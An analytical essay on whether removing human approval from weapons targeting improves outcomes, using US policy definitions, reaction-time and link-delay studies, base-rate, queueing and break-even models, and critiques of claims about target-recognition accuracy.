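# Weapons with and without a human in the loop: perception, reaction speed and decision quality

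## What a person does in a weapon's engagement loop

Under the most widely used definition, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases. Software that recognises objects in camera and radar data now makes the same autonomy possible in cheap drones and in the offices where staff officers pick targets. Some officers and engineers argue that machines already detect, track and react faster than people, so a human approval step only slows them down. Others answer that the person is there to catch the machine's mistakes. Whether removing the person from targeting and engagement improves results can differ a great deal from one weapon to the next.

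A missile flying a few metres above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last two kilometres to a warship in under seven seconds. An automatic gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx can aim and fire in that time without human action. A sailor who had to read the display, confirm that the object was hostile and press a key would use most of that time. An analyst looking at a picture of a house that software has marked as a command post usually has more time, because the house will still be there in the afternoon. Spending an extra hour finding out who else lives in it usually does the attacker little harm, and striking sooner has no benefit if the software has picked the wrong house.

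### The steps of the loop

The engagement loop is the repeated sequence of detecting, identifying, tracking, deciding on, firing at and assessing a target. A person can contribute to every step, but much more to some than to others.

Detection means picking something out from its background, such as a radar echo from sea clutter or a warm shape from a cold field. Automatic target recognition software now handles much of this, finding and classifying possible targets in sensor data. It can go through every frame of a hundred video feeds, which no analyst can. People contribute mostly beforehand, by choosing where the sensors point and what the software looks for. A person may also notice an object that fits none of the software's categories.

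Identifying the object means determining what it is and whose it is. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that the aircraft is friendly. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly jet with a broken set doesn't reply either. A person can draw on facts from outside the sensor, such as a friendly squadron's flight plan, information from a call to the next unit, or the knowledge that the family in the house with eleven parked cars is holding a funeral.

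Tracking means following the object's position and speed over time. People can add little to what a computer does here, though they may notice that the track has jumped from a truck to the bus beside it.

A person can contribute most to the decision, which covers whether to attack, with which weapon, and when. A good decision accounts for the likely harm to civilians, the number of interceptors left in the magazine, the chance that the target is a decoy, and how the enemy's government may respond.

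Once the weapon has been launched, the person may steer it, call it off or do nothing. Some drones carry terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target already chosen, so that the attack can continue after jamming cuts the radio link. Without the link, however, the person can no longer call off the attack. Finally, the person assesses whether the weapon hit, whether it hit the right target and whether a second shot is needed. A person who realises after the first shot that the supposed missile was a friendly aircraft can save the next aircraft, provided the weapon has not already fired again.

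### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only at targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects targets and fires with no person approving or supervising.

Official definitions don't use the loop labels. The best known are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one, but notes that no universal definition exists. The directive's categories line up fairly well with the loop labels.

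| Position of the person | Who or what selects the target | What the person can do during the attack | Nearest term in Directive 3000.09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | A person, or software with a person's approval | Withhold approval | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | The weapon | Watch, and stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | The weapon | Nothing | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

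The line between the first row and the other two depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the Department of Defense's definition, an operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is not such a group. An officer who sends a missile against a particular column of tanks has therefore selected the target, but if she sends it against any tank of a given model, the weapon selects the target and counts as autonomous.

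The department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do nearly everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and homing in. The weapon may even lock on to its target after launch, provided the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that only selected targets are in the seeker's view. A person "in the loop" may therefore perform only one step out of six, possibly before the weapon's own sensor has detected anything.

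The department also does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vessels, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks (too many incoming weapons at once), provided that they attack equipment and not people. The ship's gun is therefore exempt because it is a supervised defence against a sudden attack, and the strike on the house is exempt because an analyst selects the target.

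The first version of the directive dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted it, annotated the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the new definition of an autonomous weapon. The change makes little difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

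On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It directs the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a reissued directive had appeared by early October 2026, so the 2023 wording remains the latest known.

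People still use the labels differently. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that "no one can agree" on what autonomous weapons are. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), for example, classifies as on the loop a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has selected. In the directive's terms, the rifle is semi-autonomous, which corresponds to in the loop.

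The same entry classifies Phalanx as out of the loop, on the grounds that a person's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People who agree on every fact about the gun could still label it differently if they disagree about how good supervision has to be to count.

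Agreement on the label would not help much either. Suppose an officer spends a morning studying a valley, learns that the villagers have left, and launches a drone to attack any artillery piece it detects there. Nobody watches the drone after launch, and an hour later it dives on a gun. The officer is out of the loop because she chose an area and a class of target, not a particular gun or battery. Yet she made a considered decision on good information. The weakness is that the information was an hour old when the drone attacked, and a family could have driven back by then.

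A second officer approves targets from a list, clicking on a new picture every five seconds, or 720 an hour. No weapon fires without his approval, so he is in the loop in the strictest sense. But five seconds is long enough to see that a picture shows a truck and far too short to find out whose truck it is. His strikes are under closer human control than the first officer's if judged by the labels, but under looser control if judged by the thought behind each strike.

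For the first situation, the department requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. For the second, the department requires an interface that lets trained operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but it sets no minimum time for making them.

### Perception, reaction speed and decision quality

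The claim that machines now outperform people can refer to perception, reaction speed or decision quality, and evidence for one is often presented as if it covered the others.

Perception here means sorting objects into targets and everything else. A system can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless object as a target, or it can miss a real target. If it examines R real targets and detects D of them, its detection rate is D/R and its miss rate is 1 − D/R. If it raises an alarm on F of N harmless objects, its false-alarm rate is F/N. Engineers can usually reduce misses by letting the system raise an alarm on weaker evidence, but this increases false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, which matters because a miss may kill the crew on the ship, while a false alarm may kill a family at the house.

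To judge how far to trust an alarm, an operator needs to know the base rate as well as the detection and false-alarm rates. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects the system examines. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers, a system with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% will flag 9 launchers and about 20 harmless vehicles, so roughly two in three alarms will be wrong.

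Reaction speed is the time from signal to action. It is the sum of the sensor's processing time, the picture's travel time to the person, the person's response time, the command's travel time back, and the weapon's response time. A crew that flies a drone through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, loses about half a second to the distance the picture and the command must travel, in addition to the crew's own response time.

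Removing the person shortens only some terms of that sum, and how much the saving matters depends on the time available. Saving four seconds out of seven may decide whether the gun stops the missile. If analysts took two days to assemble the file on the house, removing a ten-minute approval shortens the total time by less than half of one per cent.

Decision quality is whether a choice, including whether to fire at all, was right given what the decider could have known, regardless of the outcome. An officer who shells a building without checking who is inside has decided badly, even if the shells happen to kill only soldiers. An officer who made every feasible check and was fooled by a convincing decoy may have decided well. A machine with perfect perception and instant reactions can still decide badly. It may correctly recognise an enemy tank and hit it within a second while the crew is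 climbing out to surrender, or use the last interceptor on a drone that was going to crash in a field.

Holding fire can also be the wrong choice. The Department of Defense says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". It calls the bad result an unintended engagement, in which the weapon hits people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, or does unacceptable collateral damage. That definition covers most errors of perception, but not a lawful attack that went as intended and was a poor decision.

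Decision quality is also the hardest of the three to measure. The examiner in a recognition test knows which pictures show tanks, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a decision to attack was right, even afterwards. The difficulty grows at higher headquarters, where staffs choose a course of action, a plan that assigns forces, weapons, routes and timing to a task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support software that generates, evaluates and ranks such plans, but which plan is right depends partly on what the enemy does next.

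### Controller, check and bearer of responsibility

"The human" in these debates also refers to several jobs. As a controller, a person aims the weapon, chooses its target or area, and gives the order to fire. As a check on errors, she reviews what software or a colleague has proposed and stops it if it is wrong. She may also bear responsibility for the attack, which means she has the authority to order it and must answer for it.

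These jobs have different requirements. A controller needs skill and a working link to the weapon. Someone checking the machine's decisions needs time, the authority to refuse, and a source of information other than the machine. If she sees only the software's picture and label, she can catch only the errors visible in the picture. She must also resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Responsibility depends on having authority and understanding the weapon before its use, not on personally firing it. The Department of Defense assigns the duty of care to everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons.

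Hepworth and colleagues similarly distinguish command from control. In the Australian doctrine they use, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is narrower and means getting orders carried out. They object to "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in proposals for regulating these weapons, because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. The UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The distinction is useful for explaining where responsibility can sit. But the proposal is conceptual, illustrated with an invented scenario, and gives no evidence on whether commanders who hand over control still catch the machine's errors.

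One person can hold some of these jobs and not others. A captain who switches the ship's gun to automatic keeps the responsibility but gives up most of the control, and he can act as a check only for about as long as the missile is in flight. The officer who clicks 720 times an hour is nominally a controller but a poor check, and he may well get the blame. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine, argues that accountability "cannot rest on an operator's final click under fire" and has to begin with the design of the whole process. Proof that software aims better than a gunner concerns only control, not whether anyone should check the software's choice of target.

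### What fires without individual approval in 2026

Weapons that select and engage targets without a person approving each engagement are mostly defences against incoming weapons. *Warfare* lists Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and sentry guns as systems that do this once someone has activated them, though its references stop in 2024. The Cipher Brief adds a newer kind, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which was designed to destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each intercept. This describes the drone's design, not its measured performance. The same piece says full autonomy is still rare. Most other systems in Ukraine use autonomy for terminal guidance, for navigation through jamming or to avoid collisions, and software such as Ukraine's Avengers proposes targets that people then validate.

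American officials describe their own practice more strictly. "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets," a Pentagon official said in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement is consistent with the Navy's use of Phalanx only if an older automatic gun does not count as AI. Wood and colleagues want the term dropped because of this kind of confusion. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April without an announcement, the Pentagon likewise describes current practice as "human in the loop", but it also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous ones.

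## What simple models predict about adding or removing a person

Some of the dispute over human approval is a matter of arithmetic. How much a person can contribute depends on how long a missile takes to arrive, how rare real targets are, how many cases an analyst can review in an hour, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The inputs here are illustrative except where a named study measured them, so the results show how strongly each input affects the outcome and don't describe any particular weapon or crew.

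### The time budget

The time a defender has is the distance at which the radar first detects the incoming weapon, divided by the weapon's speed. For a missile skimming the sea, the curve of the Earth limits that distance. Radar waves bend slightly around the curve, and a common approximation for the greatest range at which a radar can pick up an object is

range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √object height), with both heights in metres.

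A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 27.6 km away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 31 seconds at 900 metres a second. A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in 0.33 seconds.

Pressing a button when something appears is the fastest useful thing a person can do. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, timed 1,469 adults in New Zealand doing this. The volunteers sat in a quiet room, knew that a bull's-eye would appear every one to two seconds, and clicked a mouse as soon as they saw it. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for the delay in the screen and mouse. Other large studies listed in the paper found averages between 233 and 397 milliseconds, and slower equipment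 probably explains part of the difference. Even under these easy conditions, the volunteers failed to respond to about 3% of the bull's-eyes.

If a person takes 213 milliseconds to react to the rocket, 120 milliseconds remain for the sensor, the launcher and the interceptor's flight. This leaves no time to consider what the object is, and a soldier who wasn't expecting a rocket would react more slowly than the volunteers did. A defence against rockets at that range is useful only if it fires automatically.

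Choosing among several responses takes longer than making a single one. Hick's law, which dates from 1952, gives the reaction time as T = a + b·log₂(n), where n is the number of equally likely options and a and b are constants measured in experiments. The logarithm is the number of bits, meaning how many times one has to halve the options to get down to one. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research for interface designers, puts b at about 200 milliseconds per bit in Hick's own task, where each lamp had its own key. At that rate, going from two options to eight adds two bits, or about 0.4 seconds.

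Practice makes the slope much shallower. In one experiment in the review, two months of training reduced it from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit, and for some well-practised tasks it is close to zero. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that these reactions seldom take more than a second, however many options there are. A trained operator with eight keys can therefore press the right one within a second once she knows which it is.

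Finding out which key is right usually takes much longer, and Hick's law doesn't cover it. Liu and colleagues restrict the law to simple tasks with a learned response to each signal, in a range of about one to four bits, and say it is unclear whether the law extends to tasks that require a lot of decision-making. Checking a radar track against airline routes, or calling another ship, is not a reaction. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) provides a weak upper bound for simple decisions about whether to shoot. In its slide-show simulation, 14 students and soldiers had 20 seconds for each decision. All of them answered in time, but the computer mixed up which times belonged to which tasks.

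A missile defence with half a minute or more can include a person, but the missile gets closer while that person decides. Ten seconds spent on approval lets the slower missile come 3 km closer and the faster one 9 km closer, which is a third of the distance from the horizon to the ship. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to establish a track, the launcher needs five, and the interceptor flies at 600 metres a second. To hit the slower missile 10 km from the ship, the crew can take 27 seconds to decide. The interceptor cannot hit the faster one that far out, even without an approval step. If the ship waits to hit it at 2 km, the crew has about ten seconds to decide, with no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

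*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, uses an invented scenario to argue against requiring human approval. An American destroyer sails past a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea with its Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, set to require an operator's permission before firing. Missiles arrive at Mach 3, the alarm sounds with less than five seconds left, and the ship is lost. Montgomery blames the slow reactions of the people in the loop and argues that policy-makers' assumptions about how much time crews have are outdated.

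The timing makes that diagnosis less certain. Mach 3 is about 1,000 metres a second, so missiles coming over a horizon 27.6 km away would take about 27 seconds to reach the ship. More than 20 of those seconds pass before the alarm. If the radar had a track and the system was waiting for permission, the ship was lost because of the approval step. But if the radar picked up the missiles only 5 km out, an automatic setting would hardly have helped.

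Raising the radar would help more than either. A radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres has a horizon of about 300 km for the same low missile, which gives nearly 17 minutes' warning at 300 metres a second and five and a half at 900. The radar also needs enough power to detect a small object that far away, but the shortage of time still depends partly on where the navy puts its sensors. A captain can also decide early, by switching to automatic before entering dangerous waters. She then has more time to decide, but doesn't know what the radar will detect.

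### Delay in the control link

A person who isn't on board also has to wait for the link, and the delay varies greatly with distance and equipment. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured average delays of 26 milliseconds for commands and 175 milliseconds for video over Wi-Fi to a small hovering drone 10 metres away. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) measured about 500 milliseconds over commercial mobile networks between a remote driver turning the wheel and the result appearing on his screen. The car was parked near the driver's station, so distance accounts for very little of that delay. For military drones flown beyond line of sight, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical delay of 0.25 to 1 second each way.

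If the person only has to approve a shot, the delay occurs once and adds at most two seconds, by Thirtyacre's figures. That is a minor problem when 31 seconds are available and doesn't matter for a strike on a house. If the person has to steer, the delay affects every correction.

Thirtyacre tested how delay affects steering by having 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different amounts of added delay. He scored their positions from 1, directly behind the opponent and pointing at him, to −1, directly in front of him. A total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406 in fights that began at high speed. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at longer delays they also lost control of their airspeed. Thirtyacre thinks a drop that large would probably lose a fight between evenly matched aircraft. The score measures position, not kills, and the pilots' aircraft could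 out-turn its opponent, so the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. It is good evidence for putting the steering on board a remotely flown fighter. It doesn't settle whether the aircraft should also choose whom to attack, because a person could make that choice once, before the turning starts.

### Base rates and the value of a second look

Even with plenty of time, a human check is useful only if the software makes mistakes. Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, 50 of them hostile, and is right 95% of the time about both hostile and harmless objects. On average it flags 47.5 of the 50 hostile objects and 5% of the 950 harmless ones, which is also 47.5. Half its alarms are therefore false, even though its overall accuracy is 95%.

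Engineers call the share of alarms that are correct the precision. If b is the base rate, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

In the next version of the model, a person reviews every alarm before the weapon fires. A careful reviewer with her own source of information might reject 80% of false alarms and pass 90% of true ones, while a lenient reviewer might reject 10% and pass 99%.

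| | Hostile objects attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Software and careful reviewer | 42.75 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Software and lenient reviewer | 47 | 42.75 | 52% |

Both reviewers are in the loop, but the careful one prevents 38 wrong attacks and the lenient one fewer than five. The careful reviewer also blocks 4.75 correct attacks, or one for every eight wrong attacks she prevents, while the lenient reviewer blocks only about one for every ten. His judgement is no worse than hers by that ratio, but he changes so few decisions that a force relying on him to catch the software's mistakes will still make nine-tenths of them.

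The same careful reviewer can do more harm than good when more of the objects are hostile. Suppose half of the 1,000 objects are hostile, as might be true of vehicles in a column that scouts have already identified. The software now raises 475 true alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. On average, she rejects 20 of the false alarms but also 47.5 of the true ones, so she blocks more than two correct attacks for each wrong one she prevents. Her review may still be worthwhile if the wrong attacks would hit ambulances, but it is much harder to justify if they would hit abandoned trucks.

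Better software can also replace some of what a reviewer does. If the software in the original example were right 99% of the time about each kind of object, it would flag 49.5 hostile objects and 9.5 harmless ones. It would let through as few harmless objects as the careful reviewer does, and the weapon would hit more of the real targets without waiting for review. This is a fair argument for removing the person, provided that the software is as accurate in the field as it was in the test.

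Someone who reviews only the alarms cannot catch the software's misses. To find the 2.5 hostile objects that the software failed to flag, she would have to check the 905 objects that raised no alarm. Relying on her to catch misses therefore means giving her a much larger job and the time to do it.

### Queues of proposed targets

Suppose the software proposes 12,000 candidate targets a week, day and night, or about 71 an hour. If each review takes 20 seconds, one reviewer gets through an hour's worth in 24 minutes. If each takes five minutes, an hour's worth takes almost six hours of work, so six reviewers have to work without a break. Keeping six seats filled around the clock takes about 25 people working 40-hour weeks.

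Six reviewers who can handle 72 cases an hour could keep up with 71 if the cases came at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes. In practice, cases come in bunches, and some take fifteen minutes. Reviewers who are idle in a quiet spell can't work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and with so little spare capacity, the team needs a very long time to clear the backlog after a rush.

In the simplest queueing model, a single reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and her review times vary randomly around an average. The average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of her capacity in use. This backlog grows sharply with load, from 1 case at 50% to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

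The equivalent formula for a team predicts that a case waits about 100 minutes on average before any of the six reviewers opens it. A seventh reviewer cuts the wait to about three minutes, and an eighth to less than one. Nearly all of the delay with six reviewers comes from being one person short, but an officer who saw only that team might conclude that human review delays every strike by more than an hour and a half.

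By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of proposals the team completes per hour, so a wait of 100 minutes means that about 120 proposals are in the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to keep human review of AI output within a fixed capacity, uses the law to show that the backlog and the delay grow without limit when work arrives faster than the reviewers can handle it. With five reviewers instead of six, the backlog would grow by more than 11 proposals an hour and reach 1,920 after a week. A new proposal would then wait 32 hours.

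In the same analysis, if demand keeps growing while the staff stays the same, the share of cases that people review has to fall towards zero. If the software's output doubled every year, a team that kept spending five minutes on each case could review only one proposal in eight after three years. To avoid that, a commander can hire more reviewers, tell the software to propose fewer targets, let some strikes go ahead unreviewed, or shorten the reviews. Shorter reviews are the easiest to introduce, because a person still approves every target and nobody has to announce a change of policy.

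*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how to ration human review in civilian services such as fraud detection. Software gives each case a risk score, handles the low-risk cases, and sends those above a threshold to human experts. Each case sent to the experts delays the cases behind it, so the best policy in the model raises the threshold as the queue gets longer, leaving more cases to the software. When the software becomes less reliable, the best policy lowers the threshold, even though this lengthens the queue.

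The two adjustments can conflict. Demand for review is highest when the software is performing badly, and Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without an endless queue. They prove this for a model and have no data from a real review office. The model also expresses every cost in money, so it doesn't show how many minutes of delay are worth one wrong strike. But an army has at least as much reason as a bank to expect bad software and heavy workloads together, since both are likely in the first days of an offensive.

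How much the queue matters also depends on the target. A 100-minute wait makes little difference to a planned strike on a house, but a mobile rocket launcher that moves every 20 minutes will usually be gone by then. With one queue for both, reviewers would miss launchers while working through house files that could have waited until evening, so sorting proposals by urgency may save more time than removing the reviewers.

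### A break-even rule

Time, base rates and workload all affect whether adding a person does more good than harm. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a simple test for choosing between a human and a machine to detect failures. The test is to estimate how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and how much harm or benefit each outcome would bring, then choose the one with the better expected value. The same reasoning works for a person who reviews a machine's proposals.

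Let p be the chance that the proposed target is wrong, c the chance that the person catches the error, and H the harm of a wrong attack. Let m be the chance that review loses a correct engagement, either because the person rejects it or because she takes too long, and let L be the cost of that loss. Without review, wrong attacks cost p·H per proposal on average. With review, the cost is p·(1 − c)·H from the errors she fails to catch, plus (1 − p)·m·L from the correct engagements she loses. Review therefore pays when

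p·c·H > (1 − p)·m·L.

Staff costs are left out. H and L must be in the same unit, which requires a judgment about how to weigh sailors' lives against airline passengers' lives that no measurement can settle. In the table, 100 units represents a disaster such as the loss of a ship or an airliner.

| Illustrative case | p | c | H | m | L | Gain from review | Cost of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
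| Missile alarm in open war | 0.01 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| Missile alarm in peacetime | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 27 | 2 |
| Planned strike on a house | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.02 | 10 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Rocket launcher about to fire on a town | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 | 5 | 36 |

In open war, the approval step does 66 times as much harm as good, because nearly every alarm is real and a delay can sink the ship. In peacetime, it does more than 13 times as much good as harm. The crew's reaction times and chance of catching an error are the same, but most alarms now come from airliners, fishing boats and equipment faults. With these values of c, m, H and L, the harm equals the good when p is 40%. Knowing how often the system is wrong in current conditions therefore gives a captain a better basis for choosing between the two settings than a general view about human judgement,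 but she may not know whether the war has started.

Review is easy to justify for the planned strike. Because m is so small, even a reviewer who caught only 2% of the errors would prevent enough harm to just about offset the losses from review. This low threshold is a reason to use the rule with caution, because review can meet it and still leave almost every wrong attack in place. It also matters whether the strikes are worth making. Without review, ten proposals lead to nine correct attacks worth 10 units each and one wrong attack that does 100 units of harm, so on these numbers the force would do better not to strike. A reviewer who catches half the errors halves the expected harm and loses only 2% of the correct attacks, which makes the strikes worthwhile.

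The launcher has the same p, c and H as the house, but review is clearly not worthwhile, because the target is often lost during the wait and people in the town die as a result. However, m depends partly on how review is organised. If most of the wait comes from a queue, a reviewer who deals only with urgent targets could bring m down from 0.4 to 0.05, which reduces the expected loss from review to 4.5 and makes review just worthwhile. Reorganising won't help if the launcher will fire in ten seconds whatever the staff does.

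### Shared errors, enemies who adapt and fast opponents

All these calculations treat the reviewer's chance of catching an error as fixed, but it depends on why the software was wrong. If the software mistook a water tanker for a fuel truck because the two look alike from above, a reviewer looking at the same picture will probably make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms that look wrong in the picture and 10% of those that look right. If seven out of eight false alarms look wrong, she catches 80% overall, like the careful reviewer. If all of them look right, she catches only 10%, like the lenient one, even if she works just as hard.

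An enemy has good reason to cause the bad day deliberately. Good decoys raise p, lower c and lengthen the queue. If the six reviewers already receive 71 proposals an hour and the enemy adds 20 convincing decoys an hour, the team falls behind by about 19 cases every hour. Wang and Rachev include adversarial activity among the things that can make software less reliable, but reliability changes at random in their model, whereas an enemy would choose the moment when the reviewers are busiest. Removing the reviewers would eliminate the queue but not the decoys, and an automatic defence that fires at every decoy may have no interceptors left when the real missiles arrive.

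Enemies can exploit the human approval step. If an enemy knows that a navy waits ten seconds for permission to fire, it gains more from faster missiles and from launching them at shorter range. Enemies can also learn what triggers a defence that always fires by itself, and provoke it into shooting at an airliner.

The break-even rule is most misleading when both sides have fast systems. Two hostile warships might each have automatic defences that are permitted to fire at whatever launches a missile. If one ship's radar mistakes an echo from the waves for an attack by the other ship, it fires. The other ship's software now detects a real missile, so p is close to zero, and with seconds left the rule favours firing back without review. Those missiles appear to confirm the original alarm. Both ships may sink because of the first radar error, even though every later decision was correct by the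 rule.

The rule misses this because it treats H, the harm of a wrong shot, as fixed and limited to whatever the shot hits. Here H depends on how the other navy has set its weapons, and neither captain can observe the other's setting. Montgomery, who wants the navy to trust its automatic systems more, acknowledges part of the danger: an accidental misfire from an American ship in the South China Sea could look to China like an attack on its sovereignty and raise the risk of conflict. A person on either ship might stop the exchange if she had a reason to doubt the first alarm, such as a quiet week of diplomacy or a radar that had produced the same false echo the day before. She would need to raise that doubt before the first shot, because after it the other ship's radar would be detecting a real missile.

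## Tests of target recognition by people and by software

Whether a human check is worth the delay depends on how often the software is wrong and how often a person looking at the same object would do better. Few publicly available figures cover both. The most widely quoted ones come from a general's speeches, and the nearest to a direct comparison dates from 2024.

### From a picture to an alarm

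Automatic target recognition starts with sensor data, such as a frame of video, a thermal image, a radar return or a sound recording. The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for its 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report divides recognition into detection, classification (as a vehicle, a person or a building, for example) and tracking, which correspond to the first three steps of the engagement loop.

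The classifier is now usually a neural network trained on examples that people have labelled. For each example, the training program compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The network learns whatever features separate the labelled tanks from everything else, which may include the sand under the tracks. Developers don't write rules such as "tanks have turrets". Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Project Maven. Since 2017, this Pentagon programme has used software to find objects in drone video and, later, satellite images.

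A typical classifier gives each class it knows a raw score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

If the raw scores are 4 for a tank, 1 for a truck and 0 for a car, the software reports a tank with 94% confidence. It raises an alarm if that figure exceeds a threshold that the developers or the user chose. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier might perform at three thresholds on 100 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles.

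| Threshold | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95 | 100 | 90.5% |
| 80% | 85 | 20 | 96.8% |
| 95% | 60 | 3 | 96.1% |

The same software finds 95% or 60% of the tanks, depending on the setting. At the strictest setting, it classifies 96% of all vehicles correctly but misses 40 out of every 100 tanks. Software that never raised an alarm would find no tanks, yet it would classify 90.9% of the vehicles correctly, slightly more than at the 50% setting.

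### Murray's flash cards

General Mike Murray headed Army Futures Command, which then planned the US Army's modernisation. In 2021 he told a West Point conference that tank gunners in the Cold War trained on flash cards of NATO and Warsaw Pact vehicles. A young soldier who got 80% right counted as ready for battle. Murray said experimental algorithms could by then reach "about 98.8 percent accuracy", according to Breaking Defense.

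Murray has told the story several times, and the numbers vary. In *Future of War Will Be Hyperactive Battlefields*, Osborn quotes him as saying that there were 30 cards and that algorithms trained at Project Convergence, an Army exercise, routinely scored 98% to 99%. According to an article copied into the forum thread *Future soldier technology (modified thread)*, he told the radio network NPR in July 2021 that the pass mark was 90%. All these versions rest on Murray's own account, and none of them gives the number of images the software classified, the number of vehicle types it had to tell apart, or how often it mistook a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

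Even if every number is right, the comparison is between the minimum score a soldier needed to qualify as a gunner, 80%, and the score the software achieved, 98.8%. The gunners who passed may have averaged 82% or 97%, so the pass mark is weak evidence of what a typical gunner could do. With 30 cards, the pass mark is 24. If each card is an independent trial, a soldier who can identify 90% of vehicles has about a 97% chance of passing, and one who can identify only 70% still has a 16% chance.

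The tests probably differed in other ways too. A flash card shows a chosen view of a vehicle, whereas a sensor may pick it up through dust at an awkward angle, which would make the software's task harder. But the task is much easier if developers test the software on images from the same exercise as the training images, because the vehicles and background will be the same. Some mistakes also matter more than others. A gunner who confuses two Soviet tank models gets the card wrong but would still fire at an enemy, whereas mistaking an American tank for a Soviet one may lead him to kill its crew. A fair comparison would show gunners and software the same images, give the gunners a realistic amount of time, and count each kind of mistake separately.

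Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by a retired general and a defence technology executive, nevertheless uses Murray's figures in the argument over autonomy. It asks what a human safety standard protects if a person picks the correct target four times out of five and a machine 99 times out of 100. That treats the minimum score for a gunner as average human performance. Murray said that the algorithm "just makes a recommendation" and that the soldier behind the cannon decides whether to fire, so he was arguing only for giving the gunner better advice.

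### Soldiers against Project Maven

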